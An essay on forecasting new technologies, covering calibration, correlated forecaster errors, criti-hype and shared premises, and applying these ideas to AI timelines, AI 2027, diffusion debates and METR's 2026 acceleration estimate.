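Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 80 percent likely happen about 80 percent of the time. Two camps that are each 80 percent sure of opposing forecasts cannot both be well calibrated. Over 100 pairs of forecasts, they would together expect 160 to come true, but at most one in each pair can, so the total cannot exceed 100. The camps' average success rate is therefore at most 50 percent, and at least one camp must be overconfident. An observer can work this out before any of the forecasts are due, without knowing anything about the technology.

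This overconfidence does not depend on a shared premise. But if neither utopia nor catastrophe can happen without some premise A, anyone who is 80 percent sure of either outcome must be at least 80 percent sure of A. If the true chance of A is 30 percent, both camps have overestimated it by at least 50 points.

### Correlated errors

Forecasters have correlated errors if they tend to be wrong in the same direction at the same time. Adding more such forecasters brings little new information. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of such forecasters is worth only as much as a smaller group of independent ones.

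The size of the smaller group follows from the variance of the errors, which measures how widely they scatter. Suppose *n* forecasters all have the same error variance, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is *r*. The error variance of their average is then (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times that of one forecaster. For *m* independent forecasters it would be 1/*m* times. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters, a formula that Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, take from Clemen and Winkler:

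*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation between errors | 2 forecasters are worth | 10 are worth | 100 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

When the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.5, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a crowd of any size is equivalent to at most two. In general, the limit is 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation.

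Correlations this high are common among professionals. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied a survey of American economic forecasters that began in 1968. Averaging many forecasts gave a mean squared error (the average of the squared misses) only about 20 percent lower than a single forecaster's for economic growth and 40 percent lower for inflation. Most of the gain came from the first five forecasters. By the formula, the errors had correlations of about 0.8 for growth and 0.6 for inflation, so the survey's usual panel of about 40 people was worth 1.2 independent forecasters of growth and 1.6 of inflation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between different AI models' forecasting errors, which makes three models worth about 1.2 independent ones.

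Broomell and Budescu explain that experts often work from the same data and have had similar training. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) derives how much difference the shared data makes. Suppose that each forecaster gives a weight *w* to information everyone has and the rest to private information, and that both kinds are equally unreliable. The correlation between two forecasters' errors is then

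*r* = *w*² / (*w*² + (1 − *w*)²).

The correlation between two forecasters' errors is 0.5 if each gives half the weight to shared information, and 0.94 if each gives it 80 percent. A promoter and a critic of nuclear power who both took the number of future reactors from the official plans gave those plans all the weight. Their errors on that number had a correlation of 1, so the second forecast added no information to the first.

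### What averaging leaves uncorrected

Opposed camps might seem ideal for averaging, because one expects too much good and the other too much harm. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* uses "bracketing" for two estimates that fall on opposite sides of the truth. Larrick and Soll (2006) note that the error of the averaged estimate must then be smaller than the average error of the two judges. This is one reason the average forecast of Tetlock's hedgehogs did so much better than most individual hedgehogs.

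But two forecasters can err in opposite directions on one question and in the same direction on another. Suppose that in 1975 a promoter thought each reactor would do $100 million of net good a year, a critic thought it would do $80 million of net harm, and both accepted the forecast of 2,500 reactors of one gigawatt each. If each reactor really did $10 million of net good a year, the promoter overestimated its value and the critic underestimated it, but both overestimated the number of reactors. The world's capacity in 2000 equaled about 350 reactors of that size.

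| | Promoter | Critic | Average | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit per reactor | +$100 million | −$80 million | +$10 million | +$10 million |
| Number of one-gigawatt reactors | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 350 |
| Total net benefit per year | +$250 billion | −$200 billion | +$25 billion | +$3.5 billion |

The dollar figures are invented, and chosen so that averaging works perfectly on the first row. Averaging removes the whole error about whether reactors do good or harm, but the total is still seven times too high because both camps made the same mistake about the number of reactors. Yaniv et al. (2012) describe an estimate as made up of the truth, a constant bias and a random error. Averaging reduces the random errors but leaves any shared bias unchanged.

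The best person to add to this group is someone who doubts the official plans, as Amory Lovins did. Broomell and Budescu describe a 1978 result by the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who showed that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation is better than simply adding those with the best individual records. So a doubter who was wrong about many other things could still improve the group's average.

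### Criti-hype and the market for promises

Critics can come to share promoters' assumptions by believing their claims. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims and presents them as dangers. Horning, in *The postman always rings twice*, repeats Vinsel's example of social media. Advertising companies told customers that their advertisements were very effective at influencing users, and critics then warned that targeted advertisements were controlling people's minds. If the advertisements worked less well than the companies claimed, both the sales pitch and the warning were exaggerated.

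Vinsel partly blames research funding, which rewards people for studying the speculative risks of whatever technology is new. Horning, an essayist on technology, thinks the habit is much older. He argues that critics of television and the internet often reversed the promoters' one-sided account instead of questioning it, and assumed the technology would reshape society whatever anyone did. In 1990, Kling had found the same belief in the literature on computers.

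The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a similar complaint about ethicists in *If and Then* (2007). He describes arguments that start with something that might happen and end by demanding an immediate response to it. One example is the claim that if molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years, people need to prepare now for global abundance. The call to prepare now assumes that the possibility will come true. He argues that debating such a future makes it more credible, even when people reject it "with moral outrage".

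Nordmann illustrates this with an anthology on human enhancement, the use of technology to give people new physical or mental abilities. The first part argues for enhancement and the second criticizes those arguments. In his view, the editors treated the existence of enthusiasts as evidence that the technology was coming. He thought their first practical recommendation should have been to find out which new abilities people might actually acquire.

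Nordmann and Rip wrote in *Mind the gap revisited* (2009) that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethicists to study it. Researchers had responded with a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Much of this work was about distant possibilities such as machines that read thoughts. It mostly overlooked how deep-brain stimulation, an existing treatment for Parkinson's disease, could alter patients' moods and personalities.

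Promoters make such large promises because new fields depend on expectations to attract investment before they have anything useful to sell, as Brown and Michael (2003) explain in *A Sociology of Expectations*. The best evidence comes from Ulrike Felt's comparison of press coverage of a new class of superconductors in four countries between 1987 and 1989, which Audétat (2022) summarizes in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*. In the United States, where universities needed public support for their funding, newspapers wrote about technological dreams and competition with Japan. Newspapers in Switzerland, Germany and Austria focused more on the technical details and speculated far less about future uses. The science was the same in all four countries, so the difference in coverage probably had more to do with the need for money and attention.

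Audétat adds that worry as well as excitement can make a promise popular, and that either kind of popularity makes it more persuasive to funders. In a 1923 lecture, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane predicted that pregnancy outside the body would be possible by 1950. Aldous Huxley mocked the idea in his novel *Brave New World*, which made Haldane's prediction famous. Doctors still cannot carry a human pregnancy to term outside the body.

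Fears about a technology do not always help its promoters, however. Drexler's supporters thought that Bill Joy's essay had prompted Richard Smalley to attack the idea of molecular assemblers, and critics of nuclear power helped make reactors more expensive.

Sometimes the two forecasts shared a premise because the same people made both, rather than because critics had borrowed it from promoters. Drexler wrote the best-known accounts of both abundance and grey goo. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution predicted the end of poverty and warned of mass unemployment in the same memorandum. Robert Sinsheimer listed the likely benefits of recombinant DNA and also warned that altered organisms would escape.

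### Assessing a risk without endorsing the promise

People can study the dangers of a technology while doubting that it will work. Suppose an engineer thinks a technology has only a 2 percent chance of working, but would cause $1 trillion of damage if it did. The expected loss is $20 billion. A $1 billion precaution that halved the damage would save $10 billion on average, so it would be worth buying even though the technology's promoters are probably wrong. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Speculating about technology in ethics* adds that without early study, policy may fall behind the technology.

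Nordmann and Rip reply that this calculation leaves out the other problems people could have worked on with the same time and money. This argument about priorities is a fair objection to studying every remote danger, but it does not show that the people who study such dangers believe the promoters.

The important difference among the warnings is whether they acknowledged uncertainty. Berg and his colleagues did so in 1974, when they asked for a pause in some experiments but admitted that nobody had demonstrated the risks. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology did not, because it asked people to prepare for a technology that it said would almost certainly exist by 2020. The participants in the 2008 Oxford survey are a less clear case because their median answer implied at least a 25 percent chance that somebody would build nanotechnology weapons. Some of them may have reached that figure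 carefully, but it was still a strong claim about how likely the technology was to arrive.

Nordmann's own examples show that skeptics can also dismiss too much. He objected to the minutes of a workshop on connecting brains to computers. According to the minutes, paralyzed patients could transmit 40 bits of information a minute, up from two in 2002, and a similar rate of progress might bring them to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann saw no trend leading from those devices to the communication of thought. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that turned paralyzed people's attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. The implants detect signals for moving the mouth and throat, so Nordmann was right that they do not read thoughts, but the workshop's forecast was too early, not absurd. He also criticized the philosopher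 Nick Bostrom for refusing to rule out human-level AI by 2050, a refusal that looks sensible in 2026.

Criti-hype is criticism that takes its beliefs about a technology from the technology's promoters, but those beliefs can be true. Manufacturers valued CFCs because they were so stable. Molina and Rowland accepted that CFCs were stable and correctly warned that this stability made them a threat to the ozone layer.

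In *Assessing Expectations*, Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011) offer a more useful way to examine promises by separating claims that a technology will work, that people will use it, and that its use will be desirable. These roughly match arrival, magnitude and sign. They also criticize Nordmann and Rip for concentrating on whether the technology will work. The first industrial robot worked in 1961, but most manufacturers did not want to buy one. Brown and Michael make the related point that failed forecasts often treated technology as the only cause of change.

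### The shared premises case by case

A shared assumption explains both failures only if each forecast depended on it and neither would have failed for other reasons. The assumption also has to be specific. Almost any two failed forecasts share the assumption that the technology would be powerful, but this does little to explain why they failed.

| Pair | What both camps assumed | What happened to the assumption | Does it explain both failures? |
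|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | Engineers would build an assembler within a few decades | Late, and possibly false | Yes |
| 1960s automation | Spending would not grow enough to employ the workers whom machines replaced | False | Yes |
| Nuclear power | Utilities would build thousands of reactors, many of them breeders | False | Mostly |
| Recombinant DNA | Altered organisms would be powerful outside the laboratory | Partly false, partly late | Only loosely |
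| Aircraft | Air attack would be irresistible and decisive | False | Only the catastrophic one |
| Early internet | The internet would spread quickly | True | No |
| Food supply | The population would keep growing quickly | True | No |

Nanotechnology fits the argument best, because inventing an assembler would make both forecasts plausible again, and proof that nobody could build one would rule out both. In the nuclear case, the shared premise explains why the forecasts that depended on breeder reactors failed, but it doesn't explain what happened to the forecasts of accidents at existing reactors.

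The two recombinant DNA forecasts failed for different reasons, one involving bacteria in the gut and the other the delivery of genes to human cells. No single experiment could have tested both forecasts, so the term "shared error" describes their failures only loosely.

For aircraft, the shared premise was false, but the utopian forecast would probably have failed even if the premise had been true. Believers in an age of peace thought that fear of bombing would prevent war. That fear depends on what people expect bombers to do, even if they are wrong, and the British government went to war in 1939 despite fearing enormous casualties from bombing.

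The early internet shows that both forecasts can fail without a shared false premise. Barlow and those who feared an electronic Pearl Harbor both underestimated how well institutions would adapt, but the two forecasts that gave dates, "The Long Boom" and the devastating attack that Pew's experts expected, failed for unrelated reasons. Faster economic growth would not have made the attack any more likely. In the food case, the camps disagreed about the decisive question of whether harvests could keep up with population, so the evidence against Ehrlich was also evidence for the optimists.

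The claim therefore holds for three of the seven pairs, if nuclear power counts. Those three include nanotechnology and automation, the only pairs in which both forecasts failed on the lenient reading. The model predicts this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence for it. If the two double failures were distributed at random among the seven pairs, there would be a one-in-seven chance that both fell in this group of three. A premise is also easier to identify as crucial after it has turned out to be false.

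In all three cases, somebody publicly rejected the premise before the outcome was known. Lovins questioned the growth in energy demand, Smalley argued that assemblers could not work, and the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress explained how spending could keep people employed. Their objections give some protection against hindsight bias because they show that the assumptions were open to question at the time. They do not show that such objections are usually right. Clifford Stoll, for example, rejected the assumption that people would come to shop and read the news online, and he was wrong.

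## How much weight the record should carry for AI forecasts

AI has paired forecasts too, and in one prominent case the same people wrote both. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research and soon outperform people at almost everything. They wrote a catastrophic ending first, then a more hopeful one "starting from roughly the same premises".

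Forecasts like these usually depend on three premises:

- Capability: AI becomes able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do.
- Diffusion: firms, governments and individuals put it to use throughout society.
- Decisive impact: its use changes the basic conditions of life faster than institutions can adapt.

People who appeal to the history of technology disagree about which of these premises it casts doubt on.

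### Arguments from earlier technologies

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will become far more capable, but doubt that it will spread quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they object that utopian and dystopian visions both treat AI as a kind of separate species. They see it as a tool that people can keep under control, and they expect its large economic and social effects to take decades. They argue that separate limits slow the improvement of AI methods, the development of useful products and changes in how people work.

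Narayanan and Kapoor still expect AI to have large effects. They compare it to electricity, and Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told an audience of AI researchers that it was transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* objects to the label "normal" for that reason. The word seems wrong if gradual progress ends with machines that can replace people in much of what they do.

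Fisher and Severini put the burden of argument on those who expect AI to transform society. In their view, anyone who thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) is near must defend the claims that intelligence is possible without biology, that people can recognize it, that long historical trends are a guide to the future, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They doubt that evidence can ever fully settle these questions. Their warning is fair for trends that run back to the Big Bang, which some believers in AGI invoke, but a forecast of what AI will do by next year depends much less on such philosophical claims.

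In an April 2026 essay for Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor writes that since the First World War thinkers have repeatedly shown that some technology could destroy civilization if taken to an extreme, then moved without justification from "possible" to "soon". He says the public waits 20 or 30 years for each apocalypse, then loses interest. He concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately. The social pattern he describes helps explain why many people believe such forecasts, but the forecasts could still be true. His criticism of "soon" is more useful because it concerns timing, and events have now tested many short-range predictions by AI forecasters.

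### What a false alarm proves

One false alarm about something else does not show that the fear of AI is baseless, though a cruder version of the argument, common in public debate, claims that it does. People have also been slow to worry about real dangers, such as tobacco and lead in gasoline.

Some people who worry about AI make the reverse mistake, treating a failed dismissal as evidence for their own forecast. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms, and within about a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason not to be certain that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) is impossible, but it isn't evidence that anyone will build it.

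How much an example counts as evidence also depends on how someone found it. Suppose there have been 100 alarms about new technologies, and we want to know whether 20 or 80 of them were false. A person who goes looking for a false alarm will find one in either case, so finding one doesn't help us decide between the two. Picking an alarm at random would help, because the chance of getting a false one is four times as high if 80 were false as if 20 were. The seven pairs in the historical count are better evidence than a single anecdote because they include some successes, but nobody picked them at random either.

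Other critics object to the comparison itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that electricity and earlier machines helped people act on their ideas, while AI can do the thinking, so it may belong in a new category. On this view, slow adoption reflects how institutions behave and reveals little about the technology. The essay also points out that if past continuity were enough to rule out a break, nobody could ever correctly predict a change larger than any before it.

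That last point is right, and it limits how useful any base rate can be. But it applies equally to every technology that enthusiasts have called unprecedented, including the assembler. Excluding AI from the reference class requires evidence that it differs in a way that matters to the forecast. For forecasts about jobs, AI's ability to do intellectual work is such a difference from the 1960s, when displaced workers moved to tasks that machines could not do. It is less obviously a reason to expect hospitals or courts to change their procedures quickly. The essay itself allows that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will still be recognizable in 2035.

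### How AI forecasts have fared

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported the results when 38 of the 172 questions had been resolved. Four of the questions were about AI's results on tests. On average, superforecasters had given the results that occurred a probability of 9.7 percent, and experts had given them 24.6 percent. AI systems achieved one of these results in July 2025, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is a contest for secondary-school students. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 percent chance, and experts had given it 8.6 percent.

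Later forecasts were also too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what happened. The table shows some of these predictions.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
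| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Software tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time | 3 hours long by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
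| Large effects on GDP and employment | None by now (most forecasters) | None so far |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, a person would have forecast well by expecting what these leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months.

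The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, 28 years before the median estimate, AI produced a computer-checked proof that appears to solve one. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) recounts that in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem. Todd had given a 7 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. The AI critic Gary Marcus called this kind of progress "pure fantasy" when Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, forecast it in July 2025.

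These results complicate the warning about criti-hype. Over these 18 months, critics who took their beliefs about AI's capabilities from the companies selling it would have been more accurate than people who trusted superforecasters. But nuclear planners and nanotechnology advocates were also confident insiders, and they were badly wrong. The AI companies' record is a reason to take their next short-range capability forecast seriously, but it is much weaker evidence for their promises about society.

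In the 2022 tournament, the same groups that underestimated AI overestimated green technology, so the results don't show that technology in general arrives faster than forecasters think. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the settled questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend.

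Forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions also did little to show whose long-range forecasts to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100.

### AI 2027 against the calendar

The AI 2027 scenario is easier to check than most stories about the future because it includes many dated figures. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared these figures with what happened and estimated that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75 percent. The next month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 percent.

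The scenario began in April 2025 and reached superintelligence by the end of 2027, 33 months later. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the same progress would take 51 months, ending in mid-2029, and at 75 percent it would take 44 months, ending in December 2028. These dates are rough because they assume a constant pace, while the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development.

The average also hides large differences. On a standard programming test, the scenario had AI scoring 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5 percent. Revenue grew faster than predicted. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. The scenario's own team chose and graded the predictions, which is a reason for caution, but Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts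 he examined.

The boldest forecasts in AI 2027 are not yet due. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely year, not a firm deadline, and Palladium quotes their clarification that their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2032. It is therefore too early to judge the scenario on either the strict or the lenient reading.

In November 2026, new evidence suggested that some of the forecast developments might be arriving early. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, had spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the tests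 are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative.

Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that if METR was right, AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario did not reach until five months later. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this below 4 percent. They now expect that in 2027 a company will be able to build AI researchers it would choose over the world's best human team working without AI.

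The finding deserves some weight, but less than it got in that revision. METR's report was the largest reason for the change, and its range includes the possibility of almost no acceleration. A model that gave the result less than a 4 percent chance may also be wrong about what happens next. The forecasters are unsure why the model failed, though several simpler calculations also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

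The direction of AI forecasters' revisions during 2026 is more informative than any one date. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that Kokotajlo had expected AI to replace a leading company's human programmers in late 2029, but by April he expected it in mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027, about two years earlier than his estimate roughly eight months before. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, by contrast, moved its dates later. Nanotechnology's advocates also had no working assembler to measure, while AI forecasters can test a new model every few months.

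### Which premises the evidence supports

The evidence for the capability premise is now strong, though incomplete. According to Williams, the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. The 2026 proofs refute the idea that AI can only repeat what people already know. But computers can check answers in mathematics and programming, which isn't true of much other work. METR's evidence has the same limitation. Narayanan reports that AI lacked creativity and judgment when his group tested it on open-ended research, though he thinks it might overcome these weaknesses soon.

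Evidence on diffusion is mixed. A study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn against confusing deployment, which gives people access to a product, with diffusion. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

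Those figures are old for such a fast-moving subject. Revenue of $100 billion a year suggests that customers have since found many more uses for AI, and the share of work tasks done with it at the end of 2025 was higher than most forecasters had expected. But that growth started from a low level, and AI is still far from doing most of the work in most places.

So far, there is little evidence that AI has had a decisive impact. Software is the best test because AI spread there first. Narayanan observes that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, which some people had expected to make software engineers obsolete. These companies still need engineers, and they release software only moderately faster. Similarly, the first industrial robots took over some tasks but did not replace the factory's workers.

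The lack of large effects on GDP and employment is weaker evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view than it seems. Most forecasters expected no such effects by now, including Todd, who thought there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. AI 2027 put its leap to superintelligence in 2027. If the lack of large effects by 2026 was almost equally likely on either view, it does little to decide between them. If there were still no large effects in the early 2030s, even with AI that could do most office work, that would be strong evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor.

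In July 2026 Narayanan said their view was correct unless there was a future break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. He does not think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, because handing tasks to AI is different from automating a whole process, and neither guarantees faster progress. METR's estimate is evidence against the last part of that argument, since it measures progress itself. It does not show whether faster progress inside one company would change life outside it.

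Forecasts of social effects have been less reliable than forecasts of capability. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author of AI 2027, published an essay on what AI would be like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. The internet forecasts of the 1990s were similarly good on devices and bad on politics.

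### How one piece of evidence changes both forecasts

In the model of two camps with one shared premise, the premise had a 0.3 chance of being true. If it was true, utopia had a 0.4 chance and catastrophe a 0.3 chance. Now suppose that new evidence appears which is three times as likely if the premise is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by three:

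- odds before the evidence = 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43
- odds after the evidence = 0.43 × 3 = 1.29
- new probability of the premise = 1.29 / (1 + 1.29) = 0.56

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shared premise is true | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Utopia | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Catastrophe | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.79 | 0.61 |

Both forecasts become nearly twice as likely, and utopia remains a third more likely than catastrophe. Someone who becomes more afraid of AI after it proves the Riemann hypothesis should also become more hopeful, for the same reason.

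The ratio stays the same only if the evidence has no bearing on whether the effects will be good or bad, and it might have some. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to make very capable AI systems share human goals, so faster progress would leave less time to solve that problem. If they are right, faster progress makes catastrophe more likely. But that is a separate claim about safety research, and it needs its own evidence.

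The tournament gives some idea of whether a factor of three is realistic. On each of the four AI questions, experts assigned the actual result two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. These results were not independent, because language models improved faster than expected, which raised their scores on several tests at once. Multiplying the four ratios, which would favor the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1, would therefore overstate the evidence.

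The historical record informs the starting probability. The 0.3 was invented, but it is close to the record: the assumption both camps shared clearly turned out to be true in two of the seven pairs, the early internet and food supply. With so few cases, the 95 percent interval runs from 4 to 71 percent. The next table shows how much the result changes with different starting probabilities in that interval.

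| Starting probability | After evidence 3 times likelier if the premise is true | After evidence 30 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

When direct evidence is weak, a forecast depends largely on the historical record. Strong evidence can outweigh even a very low initial probability, so anyone who relies mainly on past failures has to argue that the direct evidence about AI is weak. That is now hard to argue about AI's capabilities, but it is still reasonable to argue about whether AI will have a decisive impact.

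The record is much weaker evidence about whether the effects would be good or bad. On the lenient reading, utopian and catastrophic forecasts failed almost equally often, so it gives no good reason to favor either camp.

### Scoring each premise separately

Treating the shared premise as a single claim can make evidence for one part of it look like evidence for the whole. Suppose that the 0.3 comes from a 0.6 chance of the necessary capability, a 0.625 chance of wide diffusion if AI has that capability, and a 0.8 chance of decisive impact if it also spreads:

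0.6 × 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.3

If research then proves that AI has the capability, the first number becomes 1 and the product rises to 0.5. Only evidence about diffusion or impact could raise it further. The chance of utopia would be only 0.2 and that of catastrophe only 0.15.

Many arguments about AI go wrong by confusing what the technology can do with its effect on the economy. An enthusiast cites a new proof as evidence that the economy is about to change, and a skeptic cites flat employment figures as evidence that the proof does not matter. Scoring forecasts of capability and of economic change separately also lets us credit people only for what they got right. Kokotajlo has earned some trust on capability, and Narayanan on how slowly organizations change. Neither record automatically transfers to the other subject, and neither settles whether superintelligence would be safe.

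The premises are not fully independent, so changing the first number may mean changing the later ones. AI that could run a company unaided might spread faster than AI that needs constant supervision, because a new firm could use it without retraining anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles, such as regulation, liability and old institutions, lie outside the AI system, and that improving its design will not remove them. This is probably their most important disagreement with AI 2027, and better test scores cannot resolve it.

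### Counting a shared source once

People who hope for opposite things may agree that AI will be transformative. If both camps got that belief from the same source, it should count once, even though their agreement looks like strong confirmation.

Suppose the premise has a prior probability of 0.3, and each camp's testimony is three times as likely if the premise is true than if it is false. If the two camps are independent, their combined testimony multiplies the odds by nine and raises the probability to 0.79. If both are repeating one source, the odds should only triple, which raises the probability to 0.56, because multiplying by nine would count the same evidence twice.

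Some overlap of this kind is easy to find in the AI debate. Landau-Taylor writes that the warnings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known prophet of AI catastrophe, helped inspire the founders of the leading AI companies. AI 2027 introduced its scenario by citing the heads of three such companies, who had all predicted AGI within five years. In November 2026, METR's report was much of the reason for a more alarming forecast from the group behind AI 2027, and Williams and Lorica relied on it as well. Those three later articles add interpretation, but they are not three more measurements of how fast Anthropic is progressing.

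Surveys can have the same weakness. Fisher and Severini examined the expert polls that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in 2014 to argue that human-level AI was likely by mid-century. About 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organized, so many of them were probably already interested in AGI.

The rule also applies to skeptics. Ten writers who doubt AI because electricity took decades to change factories are making a single historical argument. A computer-checked proof, however, does not depend on what either camp believes. Two camps that share a source on capability still count as two sources on benefits and harms if they have separate reasons for their views on that question.

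### Why the midpoint is a poor default

Settling halfway between extreme forecasts works for some questions. In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

But averaging utopian and catastrophic forecasts keeps any error they share, as it did for the number of reactors. Someone who averages the two for AI expects enormous effects, half of them good, without having asked whether the effects will be enormous.

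A forecast halfway between those of believers and skeptics is not safe either. Suppose AI is equally likely to raise economic growth to 10 percent a year or leave it at 2 percent. The average is 6 percent, and a government that planned for that rate would be wrong in both cases, though the average might still be useful for something like pricing a long-term bond.

In early 2025, Todd could not tell whether AI would keep to the faster trend that had begun in 2024 or return to the older, slower one, so he often forecast a point between them. Progress stayed on the faster trend, and those forecasts were too low. Narayanan and Kapoor think mixing their view with AI 2027 is likely to produce an inconsistent position, because the two rest on different accounts of how technology affects society. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be "wrong wholesale" rather than slightly wrong.

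It is better to give each possibility a probability and say what evidence would change it. For example, a reader might give 0.6 to slow diffusion and 0.4 to fast, then check a year later how much work AI is doing in hospitals, banks and government offices. The forecast can then move toward one view as evidence arrives, instead of staying in the middle.

### Keeping the stakes apart from the probability

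A catastrophe's severity doesn't affect its probability, so the probability should be estimated first and the severity considered when deciding what to do. A catastrophe also isn't less likely because it sounds absurd or because earlier forecasters were wrong about something else.

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by a tenth. In the model, the chance of catastrophe was 0.09 before the new evidence, so the precaution would save an average of $0.9 billion (0.09 × 0.1 × $100 billion), slightly less than it costs. After the evidence, the chance is 0.17 and the average saving is $1.7 billion, so the precaution is worth buying. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the precaution is worth buying at either probability, but the larger loss is not a reason to raise the probability above 0.17.

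Precautions can have large downsides too. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause or greatly slow the development of the most advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They would rather make society more resilient to many kinds of harm. A fair comparison has to include how bad the results of each policy would be if the forecast behind it were wrong.

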